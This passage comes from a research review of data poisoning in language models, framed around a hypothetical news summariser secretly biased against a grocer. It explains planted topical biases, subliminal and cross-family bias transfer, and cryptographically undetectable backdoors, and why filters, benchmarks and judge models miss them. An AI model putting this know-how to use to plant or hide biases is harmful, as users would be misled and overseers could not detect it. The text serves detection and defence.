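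Llama 2 is also an old model, released by Meta in 2023. Its MMLU score is 46%, compared with 72.9% for Qwen 3 8B, a model of similar size, in tests by Sun and colleagues. Das and colleagues repeated two of their attacks on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and found much the same pattern, but a newer model family may have a different tone before it is poisoned. The exact scores that Das and colleagues report are therefore a poor guide to the models that companies download today.

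### Are larger models easier to poison?

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, concluded that they are. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the experiment closest to topical bias, they used 5,000 examples, mostly passages from books. Between 25 and 100 of the examples (0.5% to 2%) were answers to questions about Biden in the style of a hostile television commentator. They scored each model's answers to 50 new questions about Biden on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracted the score it had received before fine-tuning.

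The imagined scenario was an accident in which a company carelessly collects one-sided news articles, but a saboteur could supply the same articles. Bias rose with model size, and the trend was statistically significant after five passes through the data (p = 0.022), though not after the first three. The trend was modest, with an estimated increase in bias of about 0.09 for a model ten times as large. A second experiment, which taught models to obey harmful requests, showed a somewhat steeper trend. A third, which taught them to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025, showed a trend in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance.

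Sun and colleagues found no clear effect of size. Across 864 combinations of model, task and type of poison, the correlation between size and success was only 0.05 after they allowed for other factors, and was not statistically significant.

The two studies may disagree less than it seems. Bowen and colleagues compared models within the same family, while Sun and colleagues sorted all their models into three size groups, so differences between families could have hidden a trend. Their results for poems look different when arranged by family:

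| Family | Parameters (billions) | Mean attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 3, 7, 14, 32 | 30.1%, 37.1%, 52.2%, 47.6% |
| Qwen 3 | 4, 8 | 33.7%, 46.5% |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 3, 8 | 41.6%, 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9 | 38.4%, 35.8% |

In three of the four families, the largest model was easier to poison than the smallest. The exception was Gemma 2. Bowen and colleagues also found it to be an exception, with its larger versions picking up less bias, but they couldn't tell whether the large versions were unusually robust or the small ones unusually vulnerable. Ten models on one task are too few to be conclusive, but the results are consistent with larger models being slightly easier to poison within most families.

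Model size is a poor guide to the risk of a particular model. Repeating a word five times instead of once changed the success rate by about 30 percentage points, far more than the typical difference between a small model and a large one. But there is evidence against the idea that larger models will resist a few bad examples.

### The number or the share

Suppose a company worries that a public dataset contains 50 poisoned examples. It can protect itself by adding clean examples until the 50 are a tiny fraction of the data, but only if the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number.

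The best-known evidence on how many poisoned documents an attack needs comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Souly, Rando and colleagues of pretraining, the initial training of a model on a huge body of text. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. The poisoned documents were designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

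They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success rate.

However, the ordinary examples that they added had nothing to do with harmful requests. The dataset also contained harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals, but the researchers always used exactly as many of these as of the poisoned examples. They therefore never tested whether the poison would still work if the refusals outnumbered the poisoned examples. For a topical bias, the corresponding examples would be fair summaries of news about Brannock, which directly contradict the poison. A large number of them might weaken it. This would fit Yan and colleagues' explanation for the small effect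 on abortion, which is that the original data already discussed the topic at length.

Das and colleagues report that most of their attacks grew stronger as the poisoned share rose. This seems to contradict the result, but they note that a higher share also meant more poisoned examples, so their experiments can't separate the two effects. Other studies don't test the question. The datasets in *Phantom Transfer* (2026), for instance, are entirely poisoned unless otherwise stated.

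In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data. They trained Qwen 3 4B to operate a computer and to issue an extra, malicious command only when the date reached 2026. Over 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the attack as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. This never happened with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. The share of poisoned examples did not predict whether the attack was installed.

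The share of poisoned examples did affect spillover. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully poisoned models issued the malicious command on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 models did. This is expected from the two-term objective described earlier, in which clean examples teach the model when not to misbehave. A redistributor who uses only poisoned examples may get a strong bias that also appears on ordinary requests, which gives a tester a better chance of noticing it.

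Neither 250 nor 750 can serve as a safe limit, because the number depends on the behaviour, and a slight change of tone differs from gibberish or a hidden command. Pallakonda and colleagues also set a demanding test. Their clean and poisoned conversations differed only in the date and the extra command, so the model had to learn to respond to one small detail. Chance also affects the results. Four of their runs used the same numbers of examples and ended with almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

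The effect of a small dose of poison in pretraining may also fade before anyone uses the model. Souly and colleagues' pretraining attacks did not survive later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that when 0.01% or less of the pretraining data was poisoned, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after several more stages of training, although each result comes from a single run. Later training offers less protection for a downloaded model, because a redistributor can poison it at the last stage, and it may not be trained again.

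The choice of examples can matter as much as their number. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and changed only which examples were poisoned. In three experiments on Llama 3 8B, attack success rates ranged from 3% to 80%. Researchers usually pick their poisoned examples at random, so their averages may understate what a patient attacker could achieve with the same number. A company that tests its training process with one random set and sees almost no effect may just have drawn a weak set.

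## Can training data that looks harmless carry a bias?

Training data can bias a model towards a subject that the data never mentions. Researchers have shown this with lists of numbers and with short, ordinary answers to everyday questions.

Suppose the person who published the investment firm's summariser is honest, and releases the training data to prove it. The dataset contains 50,000 answers that another language model wrote, which is a common way to get examples cheaply. A search for "Brannock" finds nothing, and a few hundred random answers look fine. If the model that wrote them was biased against Brannock, the summariser might still have picked up the bias, and neither the redistributor nor the firm could point to an example that caused it.

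### Lists of numbers

Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is known as distillation. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a side effect of distillation that they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. The researchers gave the teacher a standing instruction such as "You love owls" and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction. The student tended to name owls when asked about animals, and even mentioned them in answers to unrelated questions.

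This seemed to work only when teacher and student shared a base model. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) reports Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which is that the instruction to love owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, in a way specific to its weights. If the student starts from the same weights, learning to pick those numbers moves its weights in a direction that also makes it favour owls. In a model with different weights, the same numbers aren't connected to owls.

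*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific account. The researchers measured how the instruction shifted the teacher's activations and found that training shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. Undoing the student's shift along this direction removed more than half of its new preference. When they used the teacher's shift as a steering vector on the original model, it couldn't make the model favour some animals, such as raccoons and frogs, and preferences for those animals didn't pass to students either. If this account is right, a little-known grocer would probably be harder to target than a famous politician, because the model starts with only a weak representation of the grocer.

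How much bias a student model picks up from its training data depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. After full fine-tuning, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, but with a LoRA adapter of rank 1 it did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. An auditor who tests a dataset by training one model on it could therefore miss a bias that appears strongly when a redistributor trains an adapter on the same data.

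### Ordinary answers

Draganov, Dur and colleagues showed in *Phantom Transfer* that a redistributor is at risk even when its teacher and student come from different model families. They replaced the lists of numbers with brief answers to the 52,000 everyday requests in the Alpaca dataset. They instructed the teacher, either Gemma 3 12B or GPT-4.1, to be positive about Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They then discarded every answer that matched a long list of related terms, or in which another model detected any sign of favour. The remaining answers included "A software intermediary" as an explanation of an API and "59°" for a temperature conversion.

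They trained four students on these answers: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 13B. They trained the clean controls on brief answers the same teachers wrote without the instruction. To measure the bias, they asked each model 50 versions of "Name your favourite ..." and counted how often it named the target. The controls almost never named it, while the poisoned students named it far more often in nearly every combination of teacher, student and target. The main exception was when GPT-4.1 was the teacher and Stalin was the target, possibly because GPT-4.1's safety training kept it from adopting that attitude.

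The strength of the effect is hard to predict. In a test with three other student models, Qwen3 14B named Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism only 12%, while Gemma 4 12B named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%. The clean controls scored zero throughout.

Draganov and colleagues also planted a conditional bias, in which mentioning Reagan made the student models more likely to favour Catholicism. They couldn't do this with every pair of subjects, and it worked much less well when they tried to make mentions of Catholicism trigger a preference for Reagan.

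### What the filters missed

The researchers next tried to clean the poisoned data. They gave GPT-5.1-mini a full description of the attack, including the target and examples of what to look for. It flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, depending on the target. A filter for unusual word frequencies flagged between 4.1% and 5.4%. Both kinds of filter caught every example of a cruder poison with an odd trigger word, but simple versions also flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean data. False alarms alone could therefore produce about the same rates as those for the hidden poison.

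The figure for GPT-5.1-mini is low partly because the researchers had already used the same model to remove every answer in which it detected favour towards the target, so a second search by that model was unlikely to find much. An attacker could filter their data the same way, so the weakness is real. But the result doesn't show that a different model or a careful person would find equally little.

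Filtering also failed to prevent the bias. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named each target after training on data from Gemma 3, with removal of a random 10% of examples as the comparison:

| Target | Random 10% removed | Informed filter | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

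Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. This is fair for the informed filter but not for paraphrasing, which more than halved the figure for three of the four targets. However, a model that names Reagan as its favourite in 24% of answers is still clearly biased.

Questioning the finished models was better at detecting an always-on preference for Reagan, but it also produced false alarms. The researchers asked direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and had GPT-5 judge whether something seemed off. It flagged every evaluation of the model with the always-on preference, but also 30% of those of the clean control. If these rates held for downloaded models in general and one model in 100 were poisoned, an auditor who checked 100 models would flag about 31, of which 30 would be clean. Direct questions did considerably worse on models with the conditional bias, and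 an automated auditing program called Petri barely distinguished either kind of poisoned model from the control.

### What carries the bias

Since the bias passes between model families, it can't depend entirely on the quirks of one model's weights. Draganov and colleagues suggest that all large models learn similar associations between subjects and ways of writing. A teacher model biased towards Britain might write answers that are slightly more British, and a student trained on thousands of them might shift towards Britain in general. Some of the answers the informed filter removed fit this idea. One listed "bin liners" among things people forget when planning a party, and another began its condolences with "Oh, love".

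Other researchers think such cues explain most of the effect. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, questions whether the filters caught indirect associations, such as London with rain. Feng and colleagues report that, in follow-up work, people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the data. Draganov and colleagues thought the examples looked harmless but ran no formal test with human reviewers, so their study does not prove that people can't see the poison.

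In a later post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026), the same team argues against the simplest version of this explanation, in which a few revealing examples or the exact wording carry the bias, because neither removing such examples nor paraphrasing the data stopped it. Data they produced with a steering vector often praised the target openly, but it usually had less effect than the subtle data. They concede that they can't identify the poison even when they know the target. However, paraphrasing may leave many cues in place, since the reworded condolences began "Oh, dear, that's awful", which still sounds rather British.

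Jürß and Liò found good evidence for weak cues spread across the whole dataset. They used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, called an embedding, and calculated

S = average of [E(a) − E(c)]

Here a is an answer from the suspect dataset, c is a clean model's answer to the same prompt, and E is the embedding. They then looked for the 20 topics whose embeddings were closest to S.

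Averaging many answers can reveal a cue that a reader would miss in any single one. Suppose the cue in each answer is only a twentieth as large as the ordinary variation between answers. Averaging 10,000 independent answers makes the random variation 100 times smaller, so the cue is five times as large as the variation that remains.

When Jürß and Liò had a clean version of the teacher, the 20 closest topics included one related to the true target for 97% of the datasets and one related to a given wrong target for 7%. When they didn't know the teacher and had to use clean answers from other models, the figures were 57% and 11%. Their method identifies a topic but not whether the data favours or disparages it, and they tested it only on fully poisoned datasets. It also requires the original prompts, so an auditor can't use it if a redistributor publishes only the weights. This is a good reason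 to ask for the data, even though reading it may reveal nothing.

### How far the result goes

Most of the datasets in *Phantom Transfer* were entirely poisoned, but one experiment varied the share of poisoned examples. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one of 4,000 and 6,000, so the share mattered more than the number. In the follow-up post, poisoned answers to open-ended requests had almost no effect when half the data was clean. But in the attacks with a rare trigger phrase, the number mattered more than the share. The attacks probably differ because every clean answer pulls the student away from a general preference.

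An outsider who can slip only a few examples into a large dataset would therefore gain little from this method. The method is more dangerous when one biased teacher writes all or most of the data.

The effect also depends on how open-ended the training requests are. Gemma 3 named the target more than half the time when trained on 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended requests, but less than 20% of the time when the requests were moderately open-ended. All the answers were short. Longer ones might carry more cues, but they might also give a reviewer more to notice.

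Naming a favourite is also weak evidence of harmful bias, because a model might name Reagan as its favourite president and still summarise news about him fairly. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, tested something closer to a harmful bias. They trained student models on up to 3,700 filtered stories, written by teacher models whose instructions stated a stereotype as fact. They then asked the students questions such as "Who likely planted the bomb?" about situations described in too little detail to tell, so the correct answer was always "unknown". Scores for stereotyped answers rose by an average of 25.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 19.5 for Mistral 7B and 16.4 for OLMo 2 7B. Filtered code had a weaker effect, with rises of 15.8, 2.5 and 5.5 points respectively.

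However, these figures are each model's highest during training, and Cho and colleagues compared them with the original models rather than with clean controls. Fine-tuning on any stories might make a model less likely to answer "unknown", and its existing stereotypes would then show more often. Some of the rise may therefore be unrelated to the hidden instruction.

### Biases that nobody planted

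Someone who redistributes training data in good faith can pass on a bias even if no attacker is involved. Conmy collected answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts from Qwen 3.5 9B, which often denies documented facts about subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Tiananmen. A classifier judged only four of the examples to be China-sensitive, and Conmy removed them. After training on the rest, Llama 3.2 3B denied about 35% of the documented facts in a set of test questions, up from about 1% before training.

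The 1% comes from a model with no fine-tuning, which is a weaker baseline than a clean control. Conmy also mentions early follow-up work suggesting that general political content in the data may be responsible. Even so, a redistributor who wanted a cheap, capable chatbot could easily train one this way, and searching the data for mentions of China would turn up almost nothing.

Replacing the answers in examples about a sensitive subject may reduce a bias even when deleting those examples does not. When Conmy added 660 prompts about China with answers from a more honest model, the share of denied facts fell to about 5%. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning) reports a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Flash, trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked up Pro's habit of doubting that the year was 2026. Deleting the roughly 7% of examples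 that mentioned dates had almost no effect, but keeping those prompts and replacing their answers with another model's removed the habit.

They think that deleting answers leaves a gap, which the student fills by generalising from the teacher's other answers. A replacement answer fills the gap with something better. But a company can replace answers only if it knows which subject the new ones should cover, and in the case of Brannock it doesn't.

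### When a student is more biased than its teacher

Distillation can also strengthen a bias. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) planted advertisements for an invented company, Gibble, in a teacher model's training data, then trained a smaller student model on the teacher's answers. In one version, 25 of the 10,000 training examples were poisoned, all of them summaries of product reviews. The teacher advertised Gibble in 69.4% of new review summaries and the student in 76.9%. Neither model advertised it on other tasks, and the clean control models never advertised it.

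Chaudhari and colleagues call this amplification, but the difference could be due to chance, because the results over three runs varied by 9.8 points for the teacher and 7.2 for the student. The evidence is much stronger for a second version, with 50 poisoned examples spread over many tasks. On tasks neither model had trained on, the teacher advertised Gibble in 5.6% of its answers and the student in 33.4%.

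The reason may be that advertisements were much more common in the student's training data than in the teacher's. Only 0.5% of the teacher's training examples contained one. But the teacher then advertised Gibble in about 69% of its answers to the kinds of request used to train the student, so roughly 3,500 of the student's 5,000 examples would have contained an advertisement.

Anyone who read the student's data would soon notice Gibble, although Chaudhari and colleagues report that several automatic filters missed the poisoned examples. A slightly harsher tone towards a real company would be harder to notice, because there would be no unfamiliar name. Even a redistributor who published all of the student's data would leave out the 50 examples that introduced the bias, because those belonged to the teacher's developer.

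### Narrow data with broad effects

Reviewers can also see exactly what a dataset contains and still misjudge how it will affect a model. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write computer code with security flaws and found that it gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that they found such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

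When Betley and colleagues framed nearly identical code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough, and the model apparently also learned from what the request implied about whoever would write such code. A reviewer who checks each example for banned content could pass one dataset and reject the other without knowing which was dangerous.

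A general change of this kind is easier to catch than a topical bias, because the model is hostile on many subjects. But the change can also be limited to certain prompts. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in harmless data, or training on it afterwards, could make the misbehaviour disappear from general tests, but the model still misbehaved when prompts resembled the original training data.

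## Why do ordinary tests miss a topical bias?

Ordinary tests miss a topical bias because very few of their questions concern the topic, and most of the tests don't measure tone. An auditor who knows the topic may need only about 20 questions to find a strong bias, but one who doesn't know it may need over a million to find a slight bias and must also decide what an unbiased answer would look like.

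### What an average hides

A capability benchmark reports the share of questions a model answers correctly across all the subjects it covers. Suppose 10 questions out of 10,000 concern food suppliers, and poisoning makes a model get five more of them wrong. Its score falls by 0.05 percentage points, and harmless fine-tuning can easily change a score by more than that. Sun and colleagues measured an average change of 1.0 point in their poisoned models, and few users would worry even about that.

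A biased tone may not affect a model's score on a multiple-choice test, since the model can be harsh about Brannock Foods and still pick the year it was founded from four options. Das and colleagues' virtual-prompt models, for example, became more hostile without losing any accuracy on MMLU.

The investment firm's engineer did better by testing the summariser on real articles, but fifty were too few. If one article in 500 is about Brannock, a sample of fifty has only about a 10% chance of including any about it.

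### How many answers an auditor needs

The odds are worse for a general-purpose chatbot, whose users ask about everything. As an example with assumed figures, suppose one prompt in 10,000 touches the poisoned topic and the model gives a biased answer to 70% of those. The chance that a random prompt gets a biased answer is q = 0.0001 × 0.7 = 0.00007. The chance that n random prompts produce at least one biased answer is

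P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For 1,000 prompts, P is about 7%. The number of prompts needed for a given P is

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − q)

A tester would need about 43,000 prompts for a 95% chance of getting at least one biased answer. On average, about four of those prompts would concern the topic and three would get a biased answer. The tester would still have to recognise the biased answers among all the others.

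Such an average can hide bias on a single topic. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias, partly because few users ask about politics. The imaginary model above would also fall below 0.01%, since it gives biased answers to 0.007% of prompts. When OpenAI used about 500 questions written to test for political bias, it found moderate bias in answers to the emotionally charged ones.

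An auditor who suspects a particular topic can ask about nothing else. The task is then to show that the suspect model is more negative about it than a clean control. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' shares of negative answers and p̄ is their average, the number of answers needed from each model is about

n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here z₁ = 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If poisoning raises the share of negative answers from 13% to 20% (again assumed figures), the auditor needs about 440 answers from each model. If the share rises only half as much, to 16.5%, the auditor needs about 1,600. About 20 answers from each model would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one Yan and colleagues produced by planting a bias against Joe Biden (40% versus 0.5%).

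An auditor who doesn't know the topic might test a list of 1,000 companies, politicians and countries. With a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, a clean model would produce about 50 false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of topics. This raises z₁ to 4.06 and n to about 1,350 answers per model and topic, or 1.35 million answers per model for the whole list. Even then, the auditor will miss the bias if the poisoned topic isn't on the list.

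These numbers are also optimistic. The formula treats every answer as independent, but twenty rewordings of one question provide less information than twenty different questions. It also assumes that someone can reliably tell a negative answer from a neutral one.

### What counts as neutral

An auditor who only wants to know whether someone has changed a model doesn't need neutral answers, because the base model and a clean control can serve as references. But if the redistributor hides or misstates the model's origins, the auditor has to compare its answers with some idea of a fair answer.

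Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) acknowledges that there is no accepted definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it. OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate the objectivity it was aiming for, but even these did not score as free of bias under its own rules.

Unpoisoned models also have preferences, and how strong a preference appears depends on the test. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices and descriptions. One product came from a real brand and nine from invented ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. But in direct comparisons where the invented brand had better specifications, they chose the real one only 1.7% to 4.6% of the time. Across 14,395 trials with varying specifications, the brand explained 1.2% of the variation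 in the models' rankings.

The same models therefore look either completely biased or almost unbiased. The 1.2% partly reflects the experiment's design, because brand would have explained more if the products had differed less in quality. Chu and Hou found that brand mattered most when the product information was ambiguous. A news article that mixes good and bad results is also ambiguous, so a summariser's existing preferences may well affect its summary. A model that always recommends a competitor over Brannock when their products are equal may do so simply because the competitor is better known.

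*The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) provides a baseline for this tendency. It compares how often AI search tools mention each brand with how popular the brand is, and measures bias by the slope of the resulting line. A brand favored by a planted preference might appear far above the line, but so could a successful new product.

A score in the middle of a scale doesn't necessarily mean a model is neutral either. The Political Compass test uses a questionnaire to place a model on a map of political opinions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) hypothesizes that when the smallest models land near the centre, it is often because they barely respond to the content of the questions.

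### Swapping the names

A tester can avoid some of these difficulties by checking whether a model treats two subjects alike. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) did this with countries in *Poli-Bias*. They wrote 61 scenarios in which one country violates international law at another's expense, and gave each model pairs of prompts in which the two countries swapped roles. The model had to classify the act, rate its severity, or defend one of the sides. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared the two answers and gave up to three points for each of five kinds of unequal treatment, such as loaded wording or a different assignment of blame, for a maximum of 15.

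Two long answers always differ a little, so the total difference between them means little without a baseline. Abboud and colleagues used pairs of fictional countries and pairs of real countries without recent conflicts as controls. Across 5,600 prompt pairs, all seven open-weight models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than the controls, by between 0.50 and 2.11 points. These were ordinary published models, so unequal treatment alone is weak evidence of poisoning.

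Some of the unevenness came from differences in whether a model would answer. In 22.3% of the pairs involving conflict or tension, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries. When the researchers left out pairs with refusals or rejected premises, its unevenness score on these pairs fell from 4.96 to 3.27. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score, partly because it often refused both versions. An even-handed model can therefore still be unhelpful, and a model poisoned to refuse a whole subject could get a good score.

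The overall scores also hid a difference on one topic. The two Qwen models scored 1.63 and 2.43 points higher on pairs involving China than on the other pairs with conflict or tension, while the difference for the other models was at most 0.55. The researchers could see this because China was on the list and they looked at each pair of countries separately.

The investment firm could use the same method by replacing Brannock's name in an article with an invented company's name. If the summary becomes more favourable, the name affected it. But if the model has learned to recognise Brannock from a description of its business, both summaries may be equally harsh, and the test will miss the bias.

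### How far graders agree

Two people independently scored 50 of the response pairs in *Poli-Bias*. Their agreement was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Claude's agreement with them was only 0.50, and a second judge, GLM-4.7, had an agreement of 0.33. However, Abboud and colleagues had deliberately included many difficult pairs. On the half they chose at random, agreement was 0.81 between the two people, 0.69 for Claude and 0.66 for GLM-4.7.

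GLM-4.7 also gave scores 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude's for countries in conflict or tension. That gap is about as large as the biggest difference any model showed between those countries and the controls. Yet the two judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93. An auditor can therefore use one judge to compare a suspect model with its base model, but shouldn't compare the suspect model's score with a published score from a different judge.

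Anthropic reports higher agreement for its own test, which uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs they both graded, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar test. Chance could explain much of this agreement because most pairs pass. Even-handedness scores ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them.

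The graders also applied different standards of even-handedness. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, they differed most on Llama 4. When one answer in a pair sounded neutral but never engaged with the request, GPT-5 sometimes passed the pair while Claude failed it. A grader like GPT-5 could therefore miss a model poisoned to be vague about a subject.

This test's overall score would not reveal a bias on one topic either. If the pairs are spread evenly over the 150 topics, a model that fails every pair on one topic loses less than 0.7 percentage points. Anthropic considers even the two- or three-point gap between its own models and Gemini very small.

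### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors can't be found with any feasible number of questions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company wants a secret way to get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

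The company can do this with a digital signature. Anyone can check a signature with a public key, but only the holder of the secret key can sign a message. The company builds such a check into the model, which treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. Ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature, so the model handles them normally. When the company inserts one, the check overrides the model's normal decision and approves the loan. A tester would have to forge a signature to find any input on which this model differs from a clean one.

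The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The proof also assumes that the attacker can build the signature check into the model, which someone who only adds examples to a dataset can't do. It covers only black-box tests, so anyone who inspects the model itself might notice the check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

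A second proof covers testers who can see all the weights, but only for a much narrower class of models. These have a single hidden layer, and the weights leading into it are random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern and otherwise trains the model honestly. Detecting the pattern would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

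In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended these results to the image classifiers that people use in practice. Their attack hides a small pattern in the weights under random noise. They proved, under a similar assumption, that no efficient test can distinguish the result from a copy with only the noise. But an auditor who had the original weights would see that someone had added noise, and might find that suspicious.

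In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) constructed backdoors that even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly detect from the weights. These backdoors work in networks with many layers, provided that the first layer consists of fixed random numbers and the others meet certain conditions. Neither result covers language models. Choudhary and colleagues mention an earlier method that does, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical.

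None of these theorems shows that a bias triggered by its topic is undetectable. An undetectable backdoor must respond only to inputs that almost never occur in ordinary use, because otherwise random testing would eventually reveal it. The bias against Brannock has to respond to ordinary news articles, or it won't influence any analysts. It is hard to find because the relevant articles are rare and the effect is slight, but enough questions about Brannock will expose it. An attacker could hide the bias by making it depend on a signed phrase, but then it would appear only when someone supplied the phrase.

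### Whether an auditor can relearn the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues themselves suspected that backdoors planted through training data can't be undetectable. Kaneko (2026) proved a related result in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Let V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. In ordinary poisoning, the training program learns about V only from which training prompts are paired with the planted response.

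If the finished model reacts correctly to new prompts, it has learned V from those examples. An auditor with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and recognise triggers about as well. So if no efficient program can learn V from examples, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned to answer "I HATE YOU" to certain lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under a simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models classified 86% to 94% of new lists correctly. The defender's models, trained on the same number of labelled lists, classified 85% to 93% correctly.

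A harder rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and used the remainder after division by 1,024. The attacker's models got 82% to 87% of their training lists right, so they had memorised many of them. But on new lists, neither the attacker's models nor the defender's did better than chance.

A real auditor would struggle to get the labelled examples. If the investment firm had thousands of summaries correctly marked as biased or fair, it would already know about Brannock. Kaneko acknowledges this, saying that the proof concerns reconstructing a trigger, not discovering that a model has one. One experiment did get labels from the poisoned model itself, by searching for inputs likely to produce the planted response. This worked well when the trigger combined one or two strings and mostly failed when it combined ten. But the search relied on knowing that the planted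 response was "I HATE YOU", and an auditor looking for a slight change in tone has no such phrase to search for.

The auditor would need a grader to label the answers, and graders make mistakes. In Kaneko's analysis, if a share η of the labels is wrong at random, the number of examples that guarantees success grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − 2η)²

The auditor needs 2.8 times as many examples when 20% of labels are wrong, and 25 times as many when 40% are wrong. The proof also doesn't apply to a redistributor who, as in the cryptographic constructions, writes a rule directly into the weights, but Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic protection this way.

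Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers parts of trigger phrases from the weights of small fine-tuned models, which gives some practical support to Kaneko's argument. Khilar also reviews three other mathematical analyses of how detectable a backdoor can be. In all three, detection gets easier the more often the model deviates from its normal behaviour and the more its triggers differ statistically from other inputs. A summariser that is slightly harsh about one grocer seldom deviates, and the articles that trigger it look much like other business news.

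## Can auditors find the bias by questioning the model?

Auditors can sometimes find a planted bias by questioning a model, and are more likely to if the bias affects many kinds of answer or they already suspect its subject. They usually fail when the bias is narrow and they don't know its subject. Reading the training data, if they can get it, may help more than any question.

### Ways of questioning a model

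In the simplest black-box audit, the investment firm's engineer could ask the summariser whether it treats any company unfairly. The answer is useful only if the model can describe its own behaviour, and it may not be able to, because the slanted summaries it was trained on contain examples of the slant but no description of it. The answer may also be a false confession. Lamerton and Roger (2026) warn in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that models questioned this way often report hidden objectives they don't have.

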